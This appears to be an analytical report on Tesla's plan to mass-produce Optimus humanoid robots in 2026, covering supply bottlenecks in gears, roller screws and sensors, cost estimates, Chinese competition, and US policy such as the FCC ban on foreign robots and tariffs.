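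Engineers call the gear that slows a motor's spin a reducer. Many humanoids use a strain-wave gear, also known as a harmonic drive. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin, flexible steel cup that has teeth on the outside. The plug pushes those teeth into a rigid toothed ring at two opposite points. Because the ring has slightly more teeth than the cup, the cup slips back a little with each turn of the motor. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring:

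reduction = 200 ÷ (202 − 200) = 100

The motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, which raises the torque almost a hundredfold after friction. The gear has almost no play, so the hand at the end of the arm doesn't wobble. But the steel cup bends twice every time the motor turns. At 3,000 turns a minute, it bends 360 million times in 1,000 hours, and a small flaw in the steel or the teeth can grow into a crack.

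McKinsey lists Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco, both Japanese, and the Chinese company Leaderdrive among the few main producers of gears for robot joints. Harmonic Drive also has a factory in Massachusetts. To expand, a manufacturer needs special tools and precise measuring equipment, and its customers test the gears for a long time before approving them. McKinsey therefore thinks demand could grow faster than supply. Cycloidal gears, which use a wobbling disc instead of a flexible cup, are easier to make in volume, and robot designers could use them in some joints.

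Joints such as knees often use a linear actuator, which lengthens and shortens like a muscle. Its core can be a planetary roller screw, a threaded shaft surrounded by several smaller threaded rollers inside a nut. As the motor turns one part, the other slides along the axis. The rollers touch the thread along many short stretches, so they can carry more load and withstand harder knocks than the balls in an ordinary ball screw. The force is

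force = 2π × efficiency × torque ÷ lead

where the lead is the distance the nut travels in one turn. With a torque of one newton-metre, a lead of 5 millimetres and an efficiency of 80 percent, the screw pushes with about 1,000 newtons, enough to hold up 100 kilograms.

Roller screws may be the tightest bottleneck. McKinsey names SKF of Sweden and a few Asian companies as suppliers, and says lead times are long and there are few substitutes. Until now, most buyers have been makers of aircraft systems and heavy industrial machinery, who need far fewer screws than robot makers would. If half of the actuators in Optimus's body used one, a million robots a year would need 14 million. Some companies make roller screws in the United States, such as Curtiss-Wright's Exlar business in Minnesota, but they serve those smaller markets. Grinding accurate threads on the shaft, rollers and nut takes time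 on expensive machines, so a supplier that wants to make ten times as many screws needs many more machines or a faster process.

Bearings let these parts turn smoothly under load. China makes 40 percent of the precision bearings for humanoids, Japan 25 percent and Germany 20 percent, according to McKinsey. The United States and all other countries together make the remaining 15 percent. Companies such as Timken and RBC Bearings have American plants, and McKinsey thinks standard bearings are unlikely to run short. But robot joints often need thin, compact bearings, which only some existing factories can make.

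### Sensors, batteries and chips

Every joint needs an encoder, a sensor that measures its angle, usually by reading fine marks or a magnetic field. An error of a tenth of a degree at the shoulder puts a hand 70 centimetres away off by 1.2 millimetres, enough to miss a screw hole. China makes 40 percent of the encoders and position sensors, Japan 30 percent and Germany 15 percent. Other industries use a lot of them, but McKinsey notes that not every type reacts fast enough for a robot that has to keep its balance.

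Force sensors are scarcer. A six-axis sensor in a wrist or ankle measures pushes in three directions and twists around three axes. It uses strain gauges, thin strips whose electrical resistance changes as the metal beneath them bends. Since a push in one direction slightly disturbs the other five readings, the manufacturer has to load each sensor in many directions and calculate a correction for it. McKinsey says little of this work is automated, and car makers don't need enough of these sensors for a large industry to have developed. One of the main suppliers, ATI Industrial Automation, is in North Carolina, so the United States has the expertise to make these sensors but doesn't make them in large numbers.

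Touch sensors for the fingers are at an earlier stage. Many come from start-ups and research groups, and McKinsey sees no dominant design. A supplier cannot sensibly build a factory to make millions of fingertip sensors while Tesla is still deciding whether to put them in the hand or in a replaceable glove.

Batteries are a much smaller problem. The pack in the earlier Optimus Gen 2 holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours and costs about $300, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery*, which cites Morgan Stanley. A million of these packs a year would total 2.3 gigawatt-hours. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Tesla installed 13.5 gigawatt-hours of energy-storage batteries, almost six times as much.

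Musk is more worried about chips. He told investors in July that without Terafab, a chip factory that Tesla and SpaceX plan to build, Tesla would not have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus. That concern applies more to making ten million robots a year than one million. Tesla sells almost two million cars a year, so if each car and each robot used one processor, a million robots would raise its demand for processors by about half, and ten million would multiply it by six. If a silicon wafer yields 100 good processors, a million robots would need 10,000 wafers, which is less than a month's production at a large chip factory.

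Tesla still has to compete for that production with companies that build AI data centres. Musk thanked the memory maker Micron for reserving supplies during what he called "pretty insane pricing". He also said TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas were spending tens of billions of dollars on factories that will make processors for Optimus and Tesla's self-driving taxis. Each joint also needs its own power electronics, which Tesla designs and suppliers make. China accounts for only 30 percent of world production of these parts, so Tesla has more countries to choose from than it does for magnets.

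An analyst asked on the same call whether suppliers were willing to invest with Tesla in American factories for Optimus. Musk named Samsung, TSMC and Panasonic, which makes battery cells. His colleague Karn Budhiraj added memory, flexible circuits and small moulded metal parts. Neither named an American maker of magnets, reducers or roller screws, the parts McKinsey thinks are most likely to run short.

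Counterpoint Research, a market research company, says that the Optimus supply chain is well established and that the main suppliers are expanding in China and elsewhere to meet Tesla's target of 20,000 robots a week. This seems to contradict Musk's claim that no supply chain exists. They can both be right if Tesla found no suitable parts for sale and then hired companies, many of them Chinese, to make parts to its designs. In that case, Tesla could assemble a million robots a year in California long before the United States could make the parts.

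### What the parts cost

In the best-known comparison, Morgan Stanley estimated that in 2025 the parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them, as quoted by the newsletter writer Trader Joe in *Humanoid Buy #2* (2026). RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) gives $46,000 and $131,000 for Optimus Gen 2 and attributes the figures to an analysis that McKinsey cited. The two pairs of figures are so close that they probably come from the same calculation rather than from independent estimates.

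At a million robots a year, the difference of $85,000 per robot would total $85 billion. Tesla's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $28 billion, or $112 billion a year at that rate, so avoiding Chinese parts at those prices would cost about three quarters of its revenue.

But those prices would not hold at that volume. Analysts usually estimate a bill of materials by listing the parts, finding or guessing what a supplier would charge for each, and adding up the prices. Outside China, many of these parts come from companies that make small batches for aerospace or laboratories. The $131,000 is therefore an estimate of what the parts cost today without Chinese suppliers, and a much weaker guide to what an American factory would charge if it made roller screws by the million.

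Bank of America found a similar gap. It put the parts for a Chinese-made humanoid at $35,000 in 2025, and Western robots at the pilot stage at $90,000 to $100,000 per unit (Fortune, 2026). Some of that gap reflects how few pilot robots companies build, rather than where they build them. Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035* reports that the lower figure assumes most components come from China.

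Cost estimates for Optimus have not fallen as the design has improved. Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus*, reports that the parts of the Gen 2 cost about $55,000, including $21,000 for the legs and related hardware and $9,500 for the hands. Counterpoint puts the manufacturing cost of Optimus 3 above $60,000 in the second half of 2026, with the hands making up nearly 20 percent of the cost of parts. That would make its hands more expensive than the Gen 2's, which is plausible because they have twice as many degrees of freedom.

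McKinsey's range for humanoids in general is even wider, from $30,000 to $150,000. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that humanoids have no standard bill of materials and that data on their supply chains are poor. Analysts can therefore assume different motors, sensors and order sizes, and reach very different totals.

Musk guessed in 2022 that Optimus would cost less than $20,000, and McKinsey says the industry widely cites $20,000 as its long-term target for parts. Bank of America expects Chinese-made humanoids to fall below $17,000 by 2030. The consultancy Bain expects $10,000 to $20,000 by 2035, according to Yicai's *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says*.

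Whether American production could get there depends on how quickly costs fall with experience. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by roughly 10 to 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^n

Suppose Tesla has built 10,000 robots at $60,000 each. If the cost per robot falls 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, it would reach $20,000 after 4.9 doublings, or about 300,000 robots. If it falls 10 percent, Tesla would need to build 14 million. Starting from $131,000, Tesla would need 3.4 million robots at the faster rate and more than two billion at the slower one. A company that uses only American parts would have to bring costs down quickly or accept losses for a very long time. Tesla could also start with Chinese parts and replace them one at a time as American versions become affordable.

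A simpler robot would cost less from the start. The Chinese company Unitree sells its humanoids for about $25,000 on average, with a gross margin of roughly 60 percent, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026), so each costs about $10,000 to make. But Musk told Patel that these robots lack the intelligence and dexterity he wants from Optimus.

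### Other American factories

Other American companies plan to make far fewer robots than Tesla. In March 2025 Figure announced a California factory with an initial capacity of 12,000 robots a year and a goal of building 100,000 over four years. Agility's Oregon factory has a peak capacity of more than 10,000 a year, according to Sacra's *Tesla Manufacturing Advantage for Optimus*. In September 2026 Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a 129-kilogram robot that it makes in the United States, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026). Hyundai plans an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas, and its parts company Hyundai Mobis is to supply the actuators.

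Apptronik, based in Texas, has avoided part of the problem Musk describes. It designs its Apollo robot around parts that suppliers already sell, buys from companies in Texas and Mexico, and aims to keep the cost of parts below $50,000 per robot, according to Sacra. The contract manufacturer Jabil is its production partner, so Apptronik doesn't have to build its own factory first. Standard parts limit its design choices, though, and a hand made from them may not match the one Tesla wants.

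1X, a company with Norwegian roots, makes its NEO household robot in Hayward, California. In December 2025 it agreed to make up to 10,000 NEOs available to companies owned by the investment firm EQT between 2026 and 2030. That averages at most 2,000 a year, which Tesla's line at full speed would make in less than a day.

Actual output is far below capacity. Figure, Tesla and Agility each shipped about 150 to 500 robots in 2025, according to Sun (2026). If Agility shipped 500, it used at most 5 percent of its factory's peak capacity. Low demand may be part of the reason, since customers have little use for thousands of robots that can do only a few tasks.

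A million robots a year would also be far more than the world makes now. Companies shipped just over 16,000 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to a Counterpoint count in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. At full capacity, Tesla's line would make robots at more than 15 times that third-quarter rate. To reach the 90,000 shipments Bank of America forecast for 2026, companies would have to ship about 52,000 in the last three months.

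JPMorgan expects the United States to make 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030 and 1.5 million in 2035, according to Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*. If output grew at a steady rate between those two forecasts, it would pass a million a year in about 2033 or 2034. Figure's initial capacity, Agility's peak capacity and Hyundai's planned factory total only about 52,000 robots a year, so meeting even the 2030 forecast would require Tesla to reach at least a quarter of its target of a million a year, or other companies to build much larger factories.

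## Could robots let the United States catch up with China in manufacturing?

Robots could narrow the gap, but only if the United States built and used them faster than China does, and China is currently ahead in both. Musk is right that China has a large lead in refining and heavy industry. He is less convincing when he blames the gap on a shortage of Americans, because the United States would need far fewer extra workers to match the value of China's factory output than the difference in population suggests.

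### Musk's figures

Musk told Patel that China refines roughly twice as much ore as all other countries combined, so almost any product contains Chinese material. He also expected China's electricity output, which he uses as a rough measure of industrial capacity, to pass three times America's in 2026. He attributed China's lead mainly to its population, which is four times as large as America's and, in his view, works harder. He suspected that Chinese workers were also more productive. Because the United States has a low birth rate and many Americans are retiring, he concluded that the country can't win with people but "might have a shot at the robot front".

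The figures below come from the two countries' statistical and energy agencies and, for value added, the World Bank. The number of Chinese factory workers is a rough estimate. Value added is the value of factories' output minus the cost of the materials and services they buy.

| | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2025 | 1.405 billion | 342 million | 4.1 |
| Births, 2025 | 7.9 million | 3.6 million | 2.2 |
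| Electricity use, 2025 | 10.4 trillion kWh | 4.2 trillion kWh | 2.5 |
| Electricity use by industry, 2025 | 6.6 trillion kWh | about 1 trillion kWh | 6 to 7 |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |
| Manufacturing workers | about 100 million | 12.7 million | 8 |

Musk's population figure is correct, and his refining figure is about right as an average across minerals. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 percent, or 2.3 times as much as the rest of the world combined. Its share ranges from almost all of the world's gallium to a little under half of its refined copper. But Musk's claim that the United States mines rare earth ore and ships it to China for refining was out of date, because MP Materials stopped those shipments from Mountain Pass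 in April 2025.

The electricity figure is too high, since China used about two and a half times as much as the United States in 2025. If Chinese use keeps growing by 5 percent a year and American use by 2 percent, the ratio will reach three in about 2032. Musk may have been thinking of generating capacity, since China's power stations, wind turbines and solar panels could produce about three times as much as America's if they all ran at full power. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so China's lead in actual output is smaller.

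Total electricity use is also a poor measure of industry. Chinese industry uses more than six times as much electricity as American industry, but China's manufacturing value added is only 1.6 times as large. Much of the difference comes from heavy industry. China's aluminium smelters produce more than 40 million tonnes a year and use over half as much electricity as all of American industry. American manufacturers earn more of their money from products such as aircraft, medicines and chipmaking equipment, which need less electricity per dollar of value. China's lead is therefore larger than Musk said when measured by industrial electricity use, but much smaller when measured by value added.

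On work ethic, statistics can only show hours. Employees of Chinese companies work about 49 hours a week on average, and American factory workers about 40. But American factories produce far more value per worker:

- United States: $2.9 trillion ÷ 12.7 million = $228,000
- China: $4.7 trillion ÷ 100 million = $47,000

These figures use market exchange rates, which understate Chinese output because prices are lower there. Even if the Chinese figure were doubled to allow for that, the American figure would be more than twice as high. Americans have more machinery per person and make more expensive things, so the gap doesn't mean that they are more skilled or work harder. But it does make the number of people a bad guide to how much a country can manufacture.

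### Is America short of people?

At today's American productivity, the United States would need the following number of extra workers to match the value of China's manufacturing:

($4.7 trillion − $2.9 trillion) ÷ $228,000 = 7.9 million

That is a little more than the number of Americans who were out of work at the end of 2025. The country could not move all of them into factories, and each would need machines, materials and customers. Matching the value of China's output also would not mean matching its volume, since China makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States. But the calculation supports an objection by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who thinks the United States has plenty of people and could admit more, since many foreigners would love to come and take these jobs.

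Immigration is the quickest way to add workers, but American policy has become more restrictive. The Census Bureau estimated that net immigration fell from 2.7 million to 1.3 million in the year to mid-2025. In September 2025, immigration agents detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Many had come to install equipment that few Americans knew how to install, and Hyundai said the raid would delay the plant by at least two months. The shortage of workers that Musk describes is therefore partly a result of policy, which a government could change sooner than Tesla could build millions of robots.

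Mowshowitz also points to China's low fertility. China recorded 7.9 million births and 11.3 million deaths in 2025. When the children born that year start work in the 2040s, China will have about twice as many new workers as the United States, before counting immigrants, rather than four times as many. This weakens Musk's argument in the long run, but it matters less for the next ten years because everyone who will work in a factory in that time has already been born.

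His third objection is that many young Chinese people are out of work. The official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, reached 18.9 percent in August 2025. Since China has workers to spare, something other than labour, such as demand, must be limiting its output. Millions of robots would not automatically raise American output either, because somebody would have to buy what they made at a price that covered its cost.

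Ore refining is a good test because Musk gave it as the main example of work robots could do. He said Tesla had just finished a lithium refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, and would like to build more, but that few Americans want the work. A refinery consists mostly of furnaces, tanks, pipes and control systems, so it takes many workers to build and relatively few to run. Robots could make a refinery cheaper to build, but investors would still have to worry that Chinese refiners will cut prices before the plant has paid for itself. The Defense Department's agreement with MP Materials guaranteed the company at least $110 a kilogram for the main magnet metals, nearly twice the market price at the time.

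### The case for robots

Musk's view is better supported by the cost of labour than by the number of workers. An hour of factory work costs several times as much in the United States as in China. If robots, electricity and repairs cost about the same in both countries, so would an hour of robot work. Companies that moved production to China for its lower wages would then have less reason to stay, and could give more weight to other factors, such as distance from customers and the risk of tariffs.

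The United States would also need fewer robots than a comparison of its population with China's suggests. If each robot did the work of five people, as Musk expects, 1.6 million robots could supply the labour of those 7.9 million workers. If each did the work of only two, which is closer to UBTech's productivity figures, the country would need about four million. A production line that made a million robots a year could build enough in two to four years. Robots could also fill jobs that are hard to recruit for, such as foundry work and night shifts.

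China can use robots for the same purposes, though. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies installed almost 38,500 in 2025. These robots are mostly mechanical arms, which already do much of the welding, painting and lifting that a humanoid might do. The United States could have bought more of them at any time in the past 20 years, which suggests that a lack of suitable machines was not the only obstacle.

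The United States has an advantage in computing. Collison noted in the interview that China doesn't produce leading-edge chips and that American export bans have hurt it. Robots need these chips more for the data centres that train their software than for their own bodies. If software turns out to be the scarcest part of a useful humanoid, Tesla could be ahead even though Chinese companies ship more robots.

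### Patel's objection

Patel objected that Musk's plan is circular, because to make its first million robots Tesla would need the manufacturing strength that the robots are supposed to supply. Skilled manufacturing labour now determines who can build more humanoids, and China has more of it, so China would get large numbers of robots first and use them to extend its lead.

Musk first answered, "Well, we'll see. Maybe." He then said Tesla could close the loop "pretty quickly", and agreed when Collison asked whether a small number of robots would be enough. He hoped to reach tens of millions of robots a year after that. He said a country that made hundreds of millions a year would be the most competitive by far.

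A circular dependence doesn't make the plan impossible. People built the first machine tools without machine tools, and China built much of its own industry with imported equipment. Tesla can likewise start with human workers, foreign machines and Chinese parts, and shift jobs to robots as the robots become able to do them.

But in his reply Musk assumes that labour is what limits production. A robot that carries roller screws to an assembly line doesn't speed up the machine that grinds them, and robots can't relieve a shortage of magnets unless they can build and run a magnet plant. Musk also assumes that the first robots can do enough of the work to matter, though he guessed that Optimus 3 could do 10 to 20 percent of it. Most importantly, he assumes that China won't do the same. If both countries' robot populations grew at the same rate, China would keep whatever lead it had at the start.

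China's lead in robot parts grew partly out of the car industry, and Tesla contributed to it. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which opened in 2019, buys nearly all its parts from companies in China. Two of Tesla's car suppliers, Tuopu and Sanhua, have since invested in making actuators for robots. More than 90 percent of the key parts in Chinese humanoids now come from China, according to China Money Network's *China’s Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). A Chinese robot maker can therefore get a redesigned part from a nearby supplier within days, while an American robot maker may have to wait for a shipment and an export licence.

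### How many humanoids China makes

Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoid robots sold, but counts of shipments differ by a factor of two. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that for the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. That exceeds Counterpoint's worldwide count for the first nine months of the year. The Chinese bodies may include robots on wheels or robots that companies have built but not delivered, and they have an interest in reporting large numbers.

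The counts agree more closely on growth and market share. Smart Analytics Global's total was 272 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies about 5,100 robots in the first half of 2025. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of the robots, and buyers in China took more than 85 percent, leaving at most about 2,900 for the rest of the world.

Tesla makes several hundred Optimus robots a week, so it may now build humanoids about as fast as AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker. China Money Network reports that AgiBot built its 15,000th robot less than three months after its 10,000th, which is at least 385 a week. AgiBot, a Shanghai company, overtook Unitree in the first half of 2026. Unitree had shipped 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Shipment counts may leave out Tesla's robots because the company keeps most of them, and China's 97 percent share dates from before Tesla's new line had made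 many robots.

### Who buys them

Most of these robots don't work in factories. According to its prospectus for a stock market listing, Unitree earned almost three quarters of its humanoid revenue from research and education in the first nine months of 2025, and only about 9 percent from industry. Universities buy Unitree's robots to test their own software, and other customers hire them to dance, box or greet visitors.

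UBTech sells more of its robots for industrial work, but several of its largest orders in 2025 came from data-collection centres that local governments support. People there teach robots tasks and record the results. Tesla plans to do much the same at its Optimus Academy, except that UBTech gets paid for the robots.

The car maker XPeng, one of Tesla's closest Chinese rivals, planned to begin mass production of its Iron humanoid in late 2026 and to use the first ones as guides and sales assistants. Its chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said in November 2025 that when XPeng tried robots in its factory, a hand that tightened screws lasted only about a month, and replacing it cost far more than paying a Chinese worker. Musk's worry that Optimus could wear out after a month of use suggests that Tesla has run into the same problem.

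*China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes an industry report, released in Beijing in August 2026, which says that Chinese humanoids have moved beyond small trials to routine use at scale and cites the 40,000 shipments as evidence. But shipments don't show what buyers do with the robots, and on the same day the industry body's head spoke of trial factory lines. Even if all 22,000 robots in Counterpoint's count worked around the clock and each replaced two and a half people, they would do the work of 55,000 people, about 0.05 percent of China's factory workforce. Humanoids therefore don't yet add noticeably to China's manufacturing strength. For now, China's lead in humanoids lies in its experience of making them.

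Chinese officials have warned that the humanoid industry may be a bubble. In November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that over half were start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research. China now has more than 400 humanoid models, according to China Money Network.

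China's government supports the industry. In 2025 it announced a fund meant to attract about a trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for robotics, AI and other new technologies. In June 2026, several ministries started a programme to train humanoids in real workplaces, and a state insurer covered an AgiBot export project. Many of the 150 companies may fail, as many Chinese makers of solar panels and electric cars did. Their suppliers would survive more easily, because they can sell the same motors and gears to the remaining companies. China could therefore end up with cheaper parts even if a bubble ruins investors.

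### Why a Unitree is so cheap

Patel asked Musk whether Tesla could match Chinese humanoids that sell for about $6,000 or $13,000. Those prices fit two small Unitree models, the R1 and the G1. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs 35 kilograms, while Musk describes Optimus as 5 feet 11 inches (1.8 metres) tall.

Height raises the cost of a robot's joints faster than one might expect. If designers enlarge a robot in every direction without changing its materials, its weight grows with the cube of its height. Its limbs also get longer, so the torque that the joints need grows with the fourth power:

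(1.8 ÷ 1.3)^4 = 3.7

A robot as tall as Optimus with the G1's proportions would need almost four times the G1's torque just to hold up its own body. Lighter structures can reduce that torque but cost more, and a factory robot must also carry parts.

The hands account for much of the remaining difference. The basic G1 has 23 motors and no working fingers, while Optimus has 50 actuators for its hands alone. Unitree also makes its own motors and mostly uses simple planetary gears, which are cheaper than strain-wave gears. Universities can do useful research with a small robot that lifts two kilograms, so Unitree can sell thousands without solving the problems that delay Optimus.

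Musk told Patel that Optimus would cost more than "a small robot that is not intelligent", but not a lot more. That seems optimistic if he meant the cheapest models. Unitree's first full-size humanoid, the H1, went on sale at about $90,000. Unitree also has the advantage of already earning money on each robot, whatever its size. It can use the profit, and the 6.1 billion yuan it expected to raise from its stock market listing, to develop larger robots and better hands.

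### The American ban on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in effect banned new models of foreign-made humanoids by adding foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List. Devices on that list cannot get a new FCC authorisation, and most electronic devices need one before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. Companies may still sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and the federal government may still buy foreign robots (FCC, 2026).

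The agency acted on a finding by national security officials that outsiders could take over such robots or that the robots could spy on Americans. The officials cited actual cases, including a flaw in Unitree robots that let an attacker take over one robot and search for others nearby, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

The ban protects American makers from Chinese competition at home, but it could also cover American robots. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, a robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65 percent of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029. Actuators make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, so a robot that Tesla assembled in California with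 imported actuators would fail the test even if every other part were American.

Tesla may be able to pass the FCC's test by assembling the actuators itself. The FCC took the test from federal purchasing rules, which generally classify a component by where a company makes it, not by where its parts come from. An actuator that Tesla built in Texas with Chinese magnets and screws could therefore count as American. The test would encourage Tesla to move actuator assembly to the United States but would do less to bring back production of magnets and roller screws.

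A company that fails the test can ask the Department of War for an exemption until the start of 2028. It has to list its parts and present a funded plan for moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for a company that depends heavily on Chinese suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimates that parts from outside China cost almost three times as much as Chinese parts, so carrying out such a plan could be very expensive for a start-up.

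The ban can also hinder American factories and laboratories. The FCC has already granted Intel a waiver for foreign-made robots in its factories, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. The agency has also proposed letting a company import only 40 foreign robots for research, down from 4,000, according to K&L Gates. That would make it harder for American researchers to use the cheap Chinese robots that many of them now test software on. Fixed robot arms are exempt, so factories can still import the kind of robot they use most.

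### Tariffs on machines and materials

Tariffs on factory equipment could do more harm than the ban. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. On 28 October 2026, President Trump accepted the department's finding that these imports threaten national security. He imposed no tariffs, but ordered officials to negotiate with other countries and report within 180 days. If the talks fail, he may impose tariffs or quotas, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

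The investigation also covers milling machines, grinders and presses, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026). Critics had warned that tariffs on such machines would make factories in the United States more expensive to build. American companies bought $11.4 billion of machine tools in 2025 and imported $5.8 billion of them, according to Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026). A 25 percent tariff on those imports would add almost $1.5 billion a year if companies kept buying the same machines.

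For humanoids, the type of machine matters more than the total. Factories need precision grinders and small gear grinders to make roller screws and precision gears, and Sun found no confirmed American maker that produces either in volume. A tariff on finished screws could help an American screw factory, but a tariff on grinders would make that factory more expensive to build. The government could avoid that added expense by exempting these machines at least until an American company makes them.

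Tariffs on metals add little to the cost of a robot. In 2026 the rate is generally 50 percent on steel, aluminium and copper products and 25 percent on some goods made from them, with lower rates for certain machinery, according to Taft's *Trump Amends Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports*. If a robot contained 50 kilograms of metal at $5 a kilogram, a 50 percent tariff would add at most $125. The tariffs matter more for the steel in a new factory or refinery. In January 2026 the president chose to negotiate rather than impose tariffs on refined minerals, including those used in magnets, according to Thompson Hine's *No Section 232 tariff now on processed critical minerals* (2026).

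Companies also have to plan without knowing what the next tariff will be. The Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's earlier tariffs in 2026, and on 25 November the government proposed new ones on China, the European Union and other partners, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). A parts factory takes years to pay for itself, so a tariff that a court or the next president may remove gives investors little reason to build one.

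### Support for American suppliers

Tesla, Boston Dynamics and other robot makers asked Congress for a national robotics strategy in March 2025. In December, Politico reported that the administration was considering an executive order on robotics. Members of the House have proposed a national robotics commission, and a bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids. The FCC's ban still allows those purchases. The bill would address the security risk, but federal agencies buy too few humanoids for it to create much of a market.

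Robert Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the parts maker Novanta, thinks American suppliers of sensors, actuators and precision gears need a lot of help, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). The Defense Department's agreement with MP Materials offers a model. It guaranteed the company a minimum price and promised ten years of buyers for everything its second magnet plant makes. A similar guarantee for roller screws or gears would let a supplier order its grinding machines before robot makers could commit to large purchases. Taxpayers would bear the loss if demand for humanoids never came.

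## How much of the plan has Tesla carried out?

Tesla has converted part of a car factory and started building robots there, but by early December 2026 it had not delivered one to a customer. It makes several hundred a week on a line designed for about 20,000 a week. If "several hundred" means 500, that is 2.5 percent of the planned rate. Tesla has mostly done the parts of the plan that needed money, floor space and machinery, but it is late with those that depend on the robots doing useful work.

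### From a dancer to a pilot line

Musk announced the robot in August 2021, with a dancer in a bodysuit standing in for it. He described a machine about 5 feet 8 inches tall and said Tesla would probably have a prototype the following year. Tesla did, and the prototype walked on stage without a tether in September 2022. Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk shows off a robot that can ‘raise the roof.’* (2022) called him notoriously late on deadlines. In April 2022 he had said he hoped to start production in 2023, but at the end of 2023 Tesla had only a better prototype, the Gen 2.

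In April 2024 Musk told investors that Optimus would be doing useful tasks in a Tesla factory by the end of the year. He thought Tesla might sell it to outsiders by the end of 2025, though he called both dates guesses. Before a shareholder vote on his pay that June, Tesla published a list of achievements under his leadership. Electrek noticed a new claim on the list that the company had "deployed two Optimus bots".

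The targets then grew much faster than the number of robots. In January 2025 Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build about 10,000 robots that year. He doubted that it would build them all but expected several thousand. By May Tesla planned to build 5,000 and had begun assembling robots on a pilot line in Fremont, according to Automotive News Europe's *Tesla’s future robot legions* (2025). Musk blamed Chinese export controls on magnet materials for holding back production. Fortune (2025) reported that Milan Kovac, the head of the programme, stepped down in June.

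Sun estimates that Tesla shipped 150 to 500 robots in 2025, at most 5 percent of the original plan. Tesla may have built more, since it keeps most of its robots and a count of shipments can miss those. Musk had also expected the robots to be useful by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he admitted that none were doing useful work, according to Electrek.

### Two car lines make way for robots

That same month Tesla said it would stop making the Model S and Model X, its oldest cars, and use their space in Fremont for Optimus. It gave up few sales, since the two models and the Cybertruck pickup together made up about 3 percent of the cars it delivered in 2025. Hawkins reports in *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* that Tesla planned to start its first robot production line before the end of 2026 and eventually to make a million robots a year.

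In the spring Musk told investors that Tesla would replace the old line with the new one in about four months. He declined to predict how many robots the new line would make. Electrek called the schedule ambitious and noted that the Cybertruck had taken more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla already knew how to build cars.

Tesla converted the factory quickly. In its second-quarter update, Tesla said it had decommissioned the car lines and then begun construction for Optimus, and that it expected production later in the year. By 21 October it was building robots there. The work took less than seven months, even if crews started on 1 April, the first day of the second quarter.

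Tesla has been slower to show what the new robot can do. In October 2025 Musk said Tesla would unveil Optimus 3 in February or March 2026, and that people would need to poke it to believe it was a robot, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Tesla does not appear to have held the unveiling in those months. In October 2026 Musk promised that within a month or two Tesla would release a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. He argued that many impressive humanoid demonstrations are scripted routines that would fail in the real world, Lambert reported. Doing unprogrammed tasks is a fair test of the robot, and Tesla has until about 21 December to release the video on time.

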